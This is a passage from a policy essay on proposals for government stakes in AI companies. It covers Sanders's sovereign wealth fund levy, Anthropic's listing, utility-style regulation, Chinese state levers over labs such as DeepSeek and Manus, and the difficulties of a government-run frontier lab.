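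It is also unclear where the shares would go. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that officials considered putting AI stock into Trump Accounts (investment accounts for children) or a sovereign wealth fund. Trump ordered plans for such a fund in February 2025. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute points out that the fund still does not exist and that a president cannot create it by executive order, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

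### The Sanders levy

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the Senate on June 18. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centers, AI chips, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The tax would therefore reach chipmakers and cloud companies as well as labs. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's reporting order. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. Google, for example, could not keep its AI lab and its advertising business under the same owner.

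The company would pay by issuing new shares. If it had 100 shares, it would issue another 100 to the fund and receive nothing for them. The fund would then own half the company, and each existing share would be worth about half as much as before.

A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would vote the shares and choose as many directors as the shares entitled it to. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party. The directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so. The commission would have to publish its votes and could not coordinate the behavior of competing companies.

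The bill would take half of every class of stock, including the single founders' share that carries 50.1% of Anthropic's votes. If Anthropic had to issue a matching share and the two shares split those votes, the commission would hold half of all votes. It could block any ordinary shareholder decision, and could pass one with the support of a single small shareholder. The commission would also get a matching share in the class that lets Anthropic's trust elect most of the board, and votes in that class might deadlock.

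The bill would also make it harder for labs to raise money, because a company would have to give the fund a free share for every new share it sold or awarded to an employee. Suppose a lab is worth $1,000 after the levy, owned half by the fund and half by private investors, and it wants to sell $100 of stock to build a data center. The new investors must end up with stock worth $100, and the fund must still own half of the company. The existing private owners therefore break even only if the data center adds at least $200 to the company's value. Labs would probably borrow more, because debt does not trigger the matching rule.

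Congress has not passed the bill. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to become law under Republican control. It will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Sanders can reintroduce it under a Democratic majority, but Trump prefers voluntary stakes and could veto it. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says companies or shareholders might challenge the law's constitutionality, for the reasons Somin and the Cato Institute give.

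### Testing the $1,000 payment

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that a 5% annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,029 for each of 340 million people before administrative costs.

Finding the cash is harder, because the fund would hold shares rather than money. If it relied on dividends, the companies would have to pay out $680 billion a year, since half would go to the private shareholders who own the rest of the stock. The Congressional Research Service puts all AI-related investment in the United States in 2026 at close to $600 billion. Many AI companies are spending their income on growth, and Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

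The fund could sell shares instead. The bill provides that payments must not require sales, but it does not clearly forbid the commission from choosing to sell. If the fund sold 4.9% of its holdings every year to cover the payments, its stake and voting power in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. Sanders's two goals, regular payments and lasting public control, conflict unless the companies become very profitable.

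The $7 trillion estimate also uses prices from before the levy. If investors responded by valuing AI companies 30% lower, the fund would start at $4.9 trillion and a 5% payout would be about $720 per person. Congress would still have to decide how much of the payout to send as checks and how much to spend on services such as health care.

### After Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. It priced its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50, valuing the company at about $2 trillion. Buying the whole company at that value would cost about 38% of a year's federal revenue, up from 27% at the earlier target of $1.4 trillion.

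Anthropic's listing makes it easy for the government to buy a small stake but does little to help it gain control. The Treasury could in principle buy ordinary shares without asking the company, though 5% would cost about $100 billion and Congress would have to provide the money. The founders keep their majority of the votes, and the trust elects four of seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The government would therefore have no more say than any other outside investor.

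Trading in the shares would also create a legal problem. Officials test unreleased models and decide on export licenses, so they often know things that other investors don't. Trump told CNBC in November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about accusations of insider trading. The same worry applies to Anthropic now that its shares trade publicly.

A compulsory levy would now affect many more people, because Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Sanders could answer that the largest losses would still fall on the founders and on Amazon and Google, whose stakes are each worth more than $100 billion.

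Anthropic also has less reason to accept government money. It expected about $79.4 billion from its IPO, and Dario Amodei promised that day not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But the company has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year. If investors lost interest, it might have to accept terms it can now refuse.

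### AI as a utility

Dolan asks in his Reuters column whether governments might eventually treat AI companies as state-run utilities. The usual reason for regulating a utility is that one network can serve everyone more cheaply than several, so customers have no alternative. Frontier AI partly fits this description, because training a model costs billions and serving one more customer costs little. But several labs still compete, and OpenAI recently cut the prices of its cheaper models. The case for price control would be much stronger if one lab pulled far ahead.

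Regulators often set a utility's prices to cover its operating costs plus a permitted return on the capital it has invested. Under this formula, a lab with $50 billion in yearly operating costs, $20 billion in invested capital and a permitted return of 10% could collect $52 billion a year. Regulators would have to decide whether customers should pay for a failed training run. The formula also favors owning equipment, because rented computers add to costs but not to profit. Labs would therefore have an incentive to build data centers they did not need, which economists call the Averch–Johnson effect.

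A duty to serve would appeal to hospitals or banks that come to depend on a model, since the lab could not cut them off over a disagreement. But the duty would fit badly with limited releases like that of Mythos. Lawmakers would have to add an exception for dangerous capabilities, and someone would have to decide which capabilities count as dangerous.

Common carriage would go further than the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for all lawful purposes, because it would give every paying customer that right. A strict version would also require labs to stop their models from refusing any legal request, which would probably raise the same free speech objections as forced retraining.

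David Sacks has complained that small firms cannot absorb the cost of release approval, and the same complaint would apply to utility rules. A company with hundreds of lawyers can handle price hearings much more easily than a new competitor. Supporters could reduce this problem by regulating only the largest labs, though the rules might then protect those labs from competition.

### A public competitor

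A public lab avoids many of these legal problems because the government takes no one's property. In the 1930s President Franklin Roosevelt defended public power plants as a yardstick for judging what private utilities charged. A public AI lab could provide a similar yardstick for prices, safety testing and openness, and could work on things private labs neglect. Existing public labs, such as the Swiss one, are the nearest examples.

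Money is the main obstacle to building a public lab at the frontier. In 2026 the British government launched a £500 million fund (about $675 million) to invest in domestic AI start-ups. That is about 1% of what Anthropic must pay for its purchases and leases in the next year. A smaller public lab could still produce useful models, but it would give the state little influence over the companies building the best ones. It would also make the state a competitor of the firms it regulates.

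### Shared gains and a public voice

Supporters of public ownership argue that the public helped make AI valuable. Sanders's bill calls AI a public resource because it draws on the work of millions of people. DeHaven replies that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Congress would be taking private companies' stock. The dispute is over whether using people's work to train a model gives the public a claim to the company. Writers and programmers could have a claim to payment without the public having a claim to half the stock.

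Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, would address concerns about AI through broad taxes or generally applicable rules. The federal corporate tax already works much like a non-voting stake, since the government takes 21% of profits and has no seat on the board. But it collects little from a company that reinvests everything. Anthropic reached a value of $2 trillion after a quarter with an operating loss, and that rise benefited shareholders but produced no corporate tax revenue. Supporters of a fund have the better argument on this point, though taxes on investors who sell their shares would recover some of the difference.

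Sanders also wants the public to have a say in decisions that a few executives now make. Thierer objects that officials would decide which firms deserve support and which technical approaches to develop, and that markets are better at discovering what works. This objection applies mainly to voting stakes and golden shares. A fund that held the same small, non-voting share of every lab would not need to choose between technologies, but it would also give the public no say in the labs' decisions.

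Critics of the Sanders plan told The Center Square that it would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill partly addresses this by treating many companies that move overseas as American for tax purposes, but it could not stop investors from funding new labs elsewhere. The matching rule for new shares makes the warning about weaker investment credible. Sanders might not see weaker investment as a defect, because he says of AI that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". The two sides therefore disagree more about whether slowing AI development would be good than about whether the plan would slow it.

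### The regulator as owner

A government that owns part of a lab has a financial reason to help it grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion. DeHaven notes that the government also buys from, taxes and investigates these companies, and can prosecute or subsidize them.

A public stake would give the government only a small budgetary incentive to avoid safety delays. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI and a safety delay reduced the company's value by 10%, the stake would lose about $7 billion, or 0.13% of annual federal revenue. The political incentive could be much larger under a plan that sends checks to everyone. If AI shares fell 30%, a $1,000 payment would fall to $700, and voters might blame the officials who had blocked a model.

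Supporters can point out that the conflict exists even without public shareholdings. AI-related companies make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, so any administration has reason to fear a fall in their share prices. Sanders's bill also omits growth from the commission's goals and forbids the commission to bail out AI companies. These rules would help, but Congress would still be spending money that depended on the companies' market value. Kalash's proposal to separate the fund from the agencies that regulate or buy AI would help more if Congress also limited how much of the money it spends could come from AI shares.

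Favoritism may be the greater danger, because it does not require the state to own much. If the government held 5% of OpenAI and nothing in Anthropic, the government would profit from decisions that hurt Anthropic. Altman's suggestion that every leading lab contribute would remove that bias but put pressure on labs that preferred to refuse. Mike Masnick of Techdirt describes such offers as Trump "demanding a cut to avoid attacking these companies". That motive is unproven, although it is consistent with Trump's demand for Tan's resignation days before the Intel deal.

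Trump's own investments add to the concern because he holds tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently. DeHaven thinks the appearance alone is a reason to avoid a federal stake, and he expects the Democratic Congress to investigate the administration's existing holdings in 2027.

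## How the Chinese party-state controls its AI companies

In October 2026 state-backed investors bought a little under 5% of DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, without voting rights. The stake is about as large as the one OpenAI offered the US government, but the Chinese state has far more influence over its labs than a 5% shareholder would have. That influence comes from the Communist Party's presence inside companies, from permits, from control over data, money and chips, and from rules on which people and technologies may leave the country. Officials developed many of these tools to manage internet platforms and later applied them to AI.

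### Party organizations and golden shares

Under the party's constitution, members must form a party organization in any workplace with at least three of them, and company law requires firms to accommodate these organizations. In a state-owned company, the party committee considers major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the committee usually has no formal power over products. It trains members, passes on policy and gives officials a regular channel to managers, who often sit on the committee.

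The party's channel into a company matters most when the company is in trouble. In April 2018 regulators ordered ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to close a popular joke-sharing app because of vulgar content. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologized and promised to strengthen party work inside the company and increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

Golden shares also give the state a formal vote. In April 2021 a company backed by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. ByteDance has said that the stake concerns only its services in China. The director can't outvote the other two, but he sees the company's plans early, and the others know he represents the state.

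### The action against Ant Group

Ant Group, the payments company that Alibaba's founder Jack Ma controlled, was due to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on November 5, 2020. The listing would have raised about $34 billion, a world record. On October 24 Ma publicly criticized China's financial regulators. They summoned him on November 2, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day.

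The state forced a change of control at Ant Group, one of China's most valuable private companies, without taking it over. In April 2021 the antitrust regulator fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), and Ant agreed to reorganize under the central bank's supervision. By January 2023 Jack Ma had cut his share of Ant's votes from about 53% to 6%.

The campaign was expensive for private business. Alibaba's New York shares lost more than two-thirds of their value between October 2020 and March 2022, although American threats to delist Chinese companies also contributed. Officials now consider that experience when deciding how hard to press AI developers.

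### Filing a model before release

Since August 15, 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration. Under a technical standard from February 2024, the developer tests the model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of the answers in each sample must be acceptable.

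A company can't open an AI service to the public until the regulator accepts its file, so what officials call a filing works like a license. Baidu, the search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until August 31. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services.

The Chinese state has the power to decide whether an AI model can be released to the public, which Congress has never given American officials, but its power serves a narrower purpose. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally or for research, and the tests mostly concern what a chatbot tells the public. They might not catch a model like Fable 5, whose skill at finding software flaws alarmed Washington.

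### Data review and intelligence law

The Cyberspace Administration can also investigate how a company handles data. It opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company Didi on July 2, 2021, two days after Didi listed in New York, and soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. Didi left the New York exchange in 2022 and paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan. Platforms with data on more than a million users must now pass a review before they list abroad.

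Draft Chinese rules published in October 2026 would bar developers from exporting AI models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category of data in Chinese law, and would require a license to export models trained on "important data". The license requirement could apply even if the data never left China, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm JT&N. Models would be exempt from the license requirement if important data made up no more than 0.1% of their training material and they met several safety conditions.

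The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support state intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep it secret. An intelligence agency could plausibly use this duty to demand a copy of a lab's model weights. No such demand is publicly known, and no published ruling shows how a lab could refuse one.

Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review, finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American agencies openly use models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The comparison is useful but lopsided, because the public learned about the American arrangements through contracts, lawsuits and a free press, while a Chinese lab that helped an intelligence agency would have to keep it secret.

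### State money and chips

Foreign investors once financed much of China's technology industry. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that their share of Chinese venture capital deals, by value, fell from 54.8% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. Washington restricted American investment, and Beijing has since added limits of its own. The Chinese state has filled part of the gap with national AI funds and hundreds of billions of yuan for AI ventures.

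The Chinese state has invested in DeepSeek, a leading lab. DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June 2026, including about 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and another 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion) in October. State investors supplied about 2% of the first sum and 27% of the second, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. These investors include the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom.

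*DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports from company registry data that the second-round investors hold 17.265% of DeepSeek through a partnership without voting rights. If the state supplied 27% of that round, state investors own about 4.7% of the company. The national AI fund separately invested about 980 million yuan in June and apparently kept its voting rights, but its stake was only about 0.3% of the company at the time.

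The state can also influence which chips a lab uses. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. President Trump has since said that Beijing mostly refused to let companies buy Nvidia's more powerful H200, because "they want to develop their own" (Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*). But DeepSeek evidently still expected to buy top Nvidia chips, since it reportedly doubled its October fundraising target partly because their prices were rising.

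An American rule may increase Beijing's influence over computing power. Since November 19, 2026, the US Commerce Department has restricted overseas data centers that supply large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Moonshot and Alibaba rely on such centers more than other Chinese developers do, Triolo said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. A lab that loses its foreign computing will need more from domestic suppliers, including state-owned companies, which the government is pressing to build more data centers. Officials could then limit the computing a lab has for training without giving the lab any order.

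### Keeping companies and researchers in China

Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched an AI agent called Manus in March 2025. That summer it moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off staff in China. In December Meta announced that it had bought the company for about $2 billion.

In January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce began reviewing Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus under its rules on technology exports, foreign investment and national security, according to Business Today's *China blocks Meta Manus deal amid rising scrutiny over AI tech transfers*. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to CNN's *China blocks Meta’s acquisition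 of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus* (Liu, 2026). Beijing could claim authority over Manus, a Singapore company, because Chinese teams had developed its technology in China.

China's order blocking Meta's acquisition of Manus had more effect than one person familiar with it expected. That person told the Financial Times that the order was mainly a verbal warning, since a completed deal is hard to reverse (The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*). In August, Manus told users that it was returning to independent operation and would delete some of the data they had created under Meta's ownership, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

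The Ministry of Commerce went on to write a general rule. On October 16 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports, six of them banned outright and 17 requiring a license. The license rule would cover the weights, source code and design of any model that meets one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights;
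- it ranks among the world's top ten on some measure of performance, use or safety.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no Chinese model had met the first test as of October 20, and that the largest training runs had used about a fifth of the amount it requires. Only four models had met the second, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The third test is the most flexible because the ministry has not named a ranking, so officials could probably find one that covers almost any leading model.

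Under China's proposed export controls, whether a lab needs a license would depend on how it provides its model abroad as well as on the model's size. Foreign customers could keep using a large Chinese model through a website or app without a license, but a lab would need one to install the same model on a foreign company's servers. A lab that published the weights or ran the model on its own servers abroad could expect an automatic license, according to the ministry's explanation in *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

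The list was still a draft in mid-November, but the duty to register exports of the technologies on it took effect the day it was proposed. The duty covers sales of technology, foreign licenses and any change that puts Chinese technology under foreign control, so a company like Manus would now have to register before a sale. The first known uses of the rule were mild. On October 22 an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and that AI companies could continue business "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

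The Chinese government has gradually tightened control over foreign travel by AI workers. In 2025 officials reportedly advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. By May 2026 some staff at private AI companies needed approval for any foreign trip, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report published by The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials reportedly chose these staff for their importance to the country, regardless of rank. In late September, Bloomberg's sources reported that spouses and children of some executives also needed permission (InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026)). The government has published one related measure, introduced on September 15, which imposes exit bans on people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security,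 according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

### Steering before seizure

Beijing can already steer its AI labs without owning them, and Triolo argues that seizing them would also make them less useful, because they depend on young engineers, commercial customers and contact with researchers elsewhere. If a nationalized lab lost its best people or had to wait for bureaucratic approval, it could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. He points to official policies on pay, job mobility and support for private firms as signs that Beijing understands this. He thinks the main risk in China is that supervision gradually becomes heavy enough to slow the labs down.

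The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 20, 2025, partly supports his argument. It confirms private companies as an important part of the economy and requires fair compensation when the state takes their property. But it also places the private economy under party leadership, and Chinese courts also answer to the party. The law is therefore better evidence of leaders' current intentions than of limits on their power.

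DeepSeek's October fundraising is stronger evidence that the state steers AI companies rather than seizing them. Liang kept control and left investors almost no room to negotiate, and some state investors stayed out because of the deal's structure, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. Large state-owned companies accepted terms that a government intent on running the company would have rejected. They may have accepted because the state can get its way without their votes, but that would also be steering rather than seizure.

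Triolo's account explains the travel limits less well. A government that was very worried about losing talent would hesitate to restrict its best engineers, because ambitious ones may respond by leaving earlier in their careers or starting companies abroad. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, drew a different lesson from the Manus case in IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*: "if you start in China, you stay in China". If the limits work, they would also make a takeover easier, since researchers could no longer emigrate in protest. They could still move to another Chinese company or stop trying hard.

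### How much control tightened in 2026

Nearly all the new measures of 2026 concern companies, people or technology leaving China. In April, Bloomberg reported that regulators had told several leading technology companies to refuse American investment unless officials approved it (The Indian Express' *China to curb US investment in tech companies*). Together with the Manus order, the travel limits and the export rules, this instruction gives Beijing a say over who may buy a lab, fund it, work for it abroad or receive its weights. There is no comparable public evidence that officials decide what a private lab trains.

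The Manus order and the registration rule are official acts, but reports of the travel approvals and the investment guidance rely on unnamed sources. The agencies and companies that reporters contacted did not respond.

The measures may still have more effect together than separately. A lab that can't take American money, sell itself to a foreign buyer or rent foreign chips has to rely more on domestic investors and suppliers, many of them state-owned. If state investors keep providing a growing share of the labs' funding, as they did at DeepSeek, Beijing could end up owning much of the industry without deciding to nationalize it.

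### What would count as nationalization

A Chinese AI lab has in effect become a state lab when officials choose its leaders, direct its training and hold its weights, with no date for returning these powers to the company. A golden share or a filing rule gives the state much less control than that. The size of the state's ownership stake is a poor measure of this control. If a state fund bought 30% of DeepSeek's votes but left Liang in charge of research, the lab would change less than if the fund kept its tiny stake and officials replaced him, moved the weights to a state institute and decided what to train next.

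Triolo expects Beijing to consider taking over a leading lab only under pressure. The possible triggers he lists are a Taiwan crisis, an indispensable lab that resists guidance, a serious accident or political incident, an American breakthrough that exposes China's dependence on private firms, and a loss of control over computing. Chinese labs' use of foreign data centers already partly meets the last condition, yet Beijing has responded with export rules that make it easier for companies to run their own data centers abroad. A takeover therefore looks unlikely in the next few years unless there is a war or a technological shock.

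Outsiders might not recognize a takeover while it was happening, because each lever leaves a different public trace.

| Lever | Decision right it mainly affects | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Party organization | None formally | That it exists, but rarely what it discusses |
| Golden share | Permitted uses, through a board seat | The registry entry, but not always the terms |
| Model filing | Release to the Chinese public | Accepted services, but not refusals |
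| Data review | Listing abroad; sometimes release | Some investigations and fines |
| Intelligence law | Possession of the weights | Almost nothing |
| State funds | Profits | Shareholders, often through layers of partnerships |
| Chip policy | Training | Press reports and claims by foreign officials |
| Travel limits | None directly | Press reports from unnamed sources |
| Export registration | Release abroad and sale of the company | The rules, and cases that state media choose to publicize |

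Analysts would probably notice a transfer of majority ownership of a Chinese AI company within weeks, because it would appear in the company registry, but an order to hand over weights or change a training plan could go unnoticed for years. DeepSeek never announced its first fundraising, and some of the first public evidence of its valuation came from a Chinese luggage maker that had to tell shareholders about its 0.0114% indirect holding, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. DeepSeek is reportedly preparing to list in Shanghai. Its prospectus would have to identify who controls the company and any special voting rights, but it would not disclose a request from an intelligence agency.

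## Whether a government could run a frontier AI laboratory

A government that took over a lab would get the lab's current model, which rivals would probably overtake within months. To stay at the frontier, the government would have to keep producing new models.

### What keeps a lab at the frontier

The 2026 essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* argues that a takeover could destroy what the government wanted to control. Its author, jhallard, worked for a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab.

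Much of a lab's expertise is unwritten. Researchers have to guess which small experiments will still work in a huge training run, and why a promising run disappointed. Officials can seize code and data but not this judgment. Researchers can take it to a rival because California does not enforce noncompete agreements.

Hiring talented people is not enough either. In 2025 Meta recruited leading researchers with pay packages reportedly worth as much as $1 billion over several years, according to City Journal. But in early 2026 jhallard judged that Meta still had not rejoined the top US labs.

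Speed matters because engineers use each model to write the software for the next, so a delay slows later work too. Customers supply feedback that improves future models, and their spending supports the lab's valuation, which helps it raise money for more chips. A lab that falls behind could therefore lose staff, data and capital at the same time.

### From compelled access to a lost lead

jhallard invents a scenario in which Washington keeps increasing the pressure on Anthropic after their 2026 dispute. The table sets each step against the public record.

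| Step in the scenario | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The military compels access to an existing model, which falls behind within a quarter | Partial: the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA but did not, though models do age quickly |
| It gets the newest model, which refuses some military requests | Partial: Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, but no such clash is public |
| The government forces the lab to retrain the model | None |
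| Staff stop working late, and the retraining takes twice as long as usual | None beyond the author's experience |
| Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, which forces a reorganization | Mixed: researchers do leave over principle, but labs have recovered |
| Investors lower the lab's value, and it struggles to pay for computing | Mostly contrary: Anthropic's value rose after the Pentagon blacklisted it |
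| The government guarantees the lab's debts and takes board seats | Precedents at AIG and General Motors, but none at a lab |
| More staff and customers leave, and the lab falls behind | Some customers reacted to the 2026 dispute, but no lab has gone through the whole sequence |

The best evidence that staff can defy their managers comes from OpenAI, where more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened in November 2023 to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, which it did within days. A director appointed by the government could face the same threat. Politics can also push individuals out. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that the researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had called China a security threat.

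However, protest is much more common than resignation. More than 560 Google employees signed a letter against military AI contracts in April 2026, according to The Daily Brief's *What Happens If Washington Nationalizes AI?* (2026), but signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than quitting. Labs also lose people regularly. Retention data in *Anthropic sets the pace in the talent race* suggest that 20% of Anthropic's new employees and 33% of OpenAI's leave within two years. OpenAI still released ChatGPT about two years after Anthropic's founders left. A few resignations would therefore probably not ruin a lab, unless they emptied a critical team or discouraged others from joining.

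The financial steps are a poor match for conditions in 2026. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, thezvi calculates, nearly twice what it must pay for purchases and leases within a year. Investors can still change their minds quickly. In October, some cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week after seeing more of its finances, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Anthropic also depends on five customers for about a quarter of its revenue (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*). If a takeover drove away two of them, it would cost the lab roughly 10% of its sales on average.

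### Pay, clearances and money

Most white-collar federal employees cannot earn more than about $197,000 in 2026. Axios reports that the best-paid AI researchers have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A $100 million package spread over four years pays $25 million a year, about 127 times that limit.

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) calls the workforce the biggest hurdle to a government AI program. A paper by a Vanderbilt University policy group had suggested that public AI could rely on cheaper, mission-driven staff, and Lockwood replies that no such people exist in AI. That is too strong, because OpenAI attracted leading researchers as a nonprofit, when they had little chance of getting rich there. But staff who joined a company to keep AI out of government hands would be unlikely to take a pay cut to work for the government.

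Congress could solve the pay problem by exempting a state lab from federal pay limits. If the lab paid 200 essential researchers $10 million a year each, the total would be $2 billion, about 3% of what Anthropic owes for purchases and leases in the next year. Winning political support would be harder than finding the money, since legislators would have to defend salaries about 25 times the president's.

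Security clearances would cause longer delays. In 2025 the government took about eight months on average to process the fastest 90% of applications for a Top Secret clearance. A lab that could not give new staff any real work until they were cleared would lose months of work from each recruit. By jhallard's estimate, the leading US labs were only about seven months ahead of their Chinese competitors in early 2026.

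Full clearances generally require US citizenship, which would exclude many researchers. In 2023 about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to a Georgetown University estimate in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. That figure includes naturalized citizens, who can get clearances, and Americans who studied abroad. The labs do not publish their own figures. Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* reports that the government approved H-1B work visas for 219 Anthropic employees between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That is about 4% of the company's current staff, but it leaves out permanent residents and people on other visas.

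In early discussions of the June 2026 executive order, officials considered barring foreign nationals from working on the most advanced models, but the idea never reached a draft, according to Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*. Researchers who faced such a ban could go to Chinese companies and universities, which now do frontier work too (Carnegie Endowment (2025)). But Metz and Tan report that of 100 top Chinese researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, despite visa problems and growing hostility.

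Just Security proposes matching security checks to each person's access. Most employees would need only basic screening, those who test unreleased models for cyber or biological dangers would need a closer review, and the few who can move raw weights would need the strictest vetting. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) reports that the defense industry already depends on immigrants, who make up half of its workers with advanced science and engineering degrees. Hiring Chinese citizens would remain difficult, since a lab would need a separate license for each one who worked with export-controlled technology, and the rules for military technology generally forbid such licenses.

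The federal government could afford a frontier AI laboratory, but only if Congress treated it as a national priority on the scale of a major weapons program rather than as an ordinary science project. The Congressional Research Service estimates that AI investment in 2026 will be close to $600 billion. That is about three times all federal spending on research and development, and about 70 times the budget of the Energy Department's Office of Science, which funds many of the national laboratories.

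### Government research that succeeded

The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years, and its laboratory at Los Alamos faced some of the same staffing problems. The Army planned to make the scientists officers, but several leading physicists objected and the laboratory stayed civilian. The government also made exceptions for foreigners it needed. Enrico Fermi was legally an enemy alien for most of 1942, the year he produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. Admitting foreigners also harmed security, because the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, who came with the British team, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

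Los Alamos had advantages that a state AI lab would lack. No private company was trying to hire its physicists to build a rival bomb, and fear of a German weapon persuaded many of them to join. An attack on the United States might motivate AI researchers in a similar way, but a contract dispute would not.

Contractors have kept government laboratories productive in peacetime too. They run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. *Reinventing Public R&D* (Jaffe and Lerner, 2001) examined how these laboratories performed after Congress encouraged them to commercialize their inventions in the 1980s. The laboratories gradually came to produce as many patents per research dollar as universities did, and other inventors cited the patents at least as often as before. The result suggests that rules and incentives can matter as much as ownership, although patents don't measure whether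 a laboratory could develop a new AI model before Google does.

The government also has strengths that no lab can match. It owns land with power connections, can speed up permits and can use the DPA to put its orders for chips and transformers first. Its agencies have long experience protecting secrets from foreign spies. The government can also borrow more cheaply. Anthropic's junior debt yields about 8.5%, according to thezvi, so if the Treasury could borrow at 5%, the state would save $3.5 billion a year on every $100 billion of data centers. But Washington could offer private labs most of this help without running a lab itself.

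### If AI systems do the research

The argument for leaving the labs alone depends on researchers being able to quit, and the labs are trying to need fewer researchers. Anthropic, which was about to sell shares, reported that Claude wrote 90% of contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. It also said that its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development in August with only general human direction, up from 1% in March, InfoCom reports.

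InfoCom cites an estimate by Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now build frontier models. They caution that limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns to research could prevent this.

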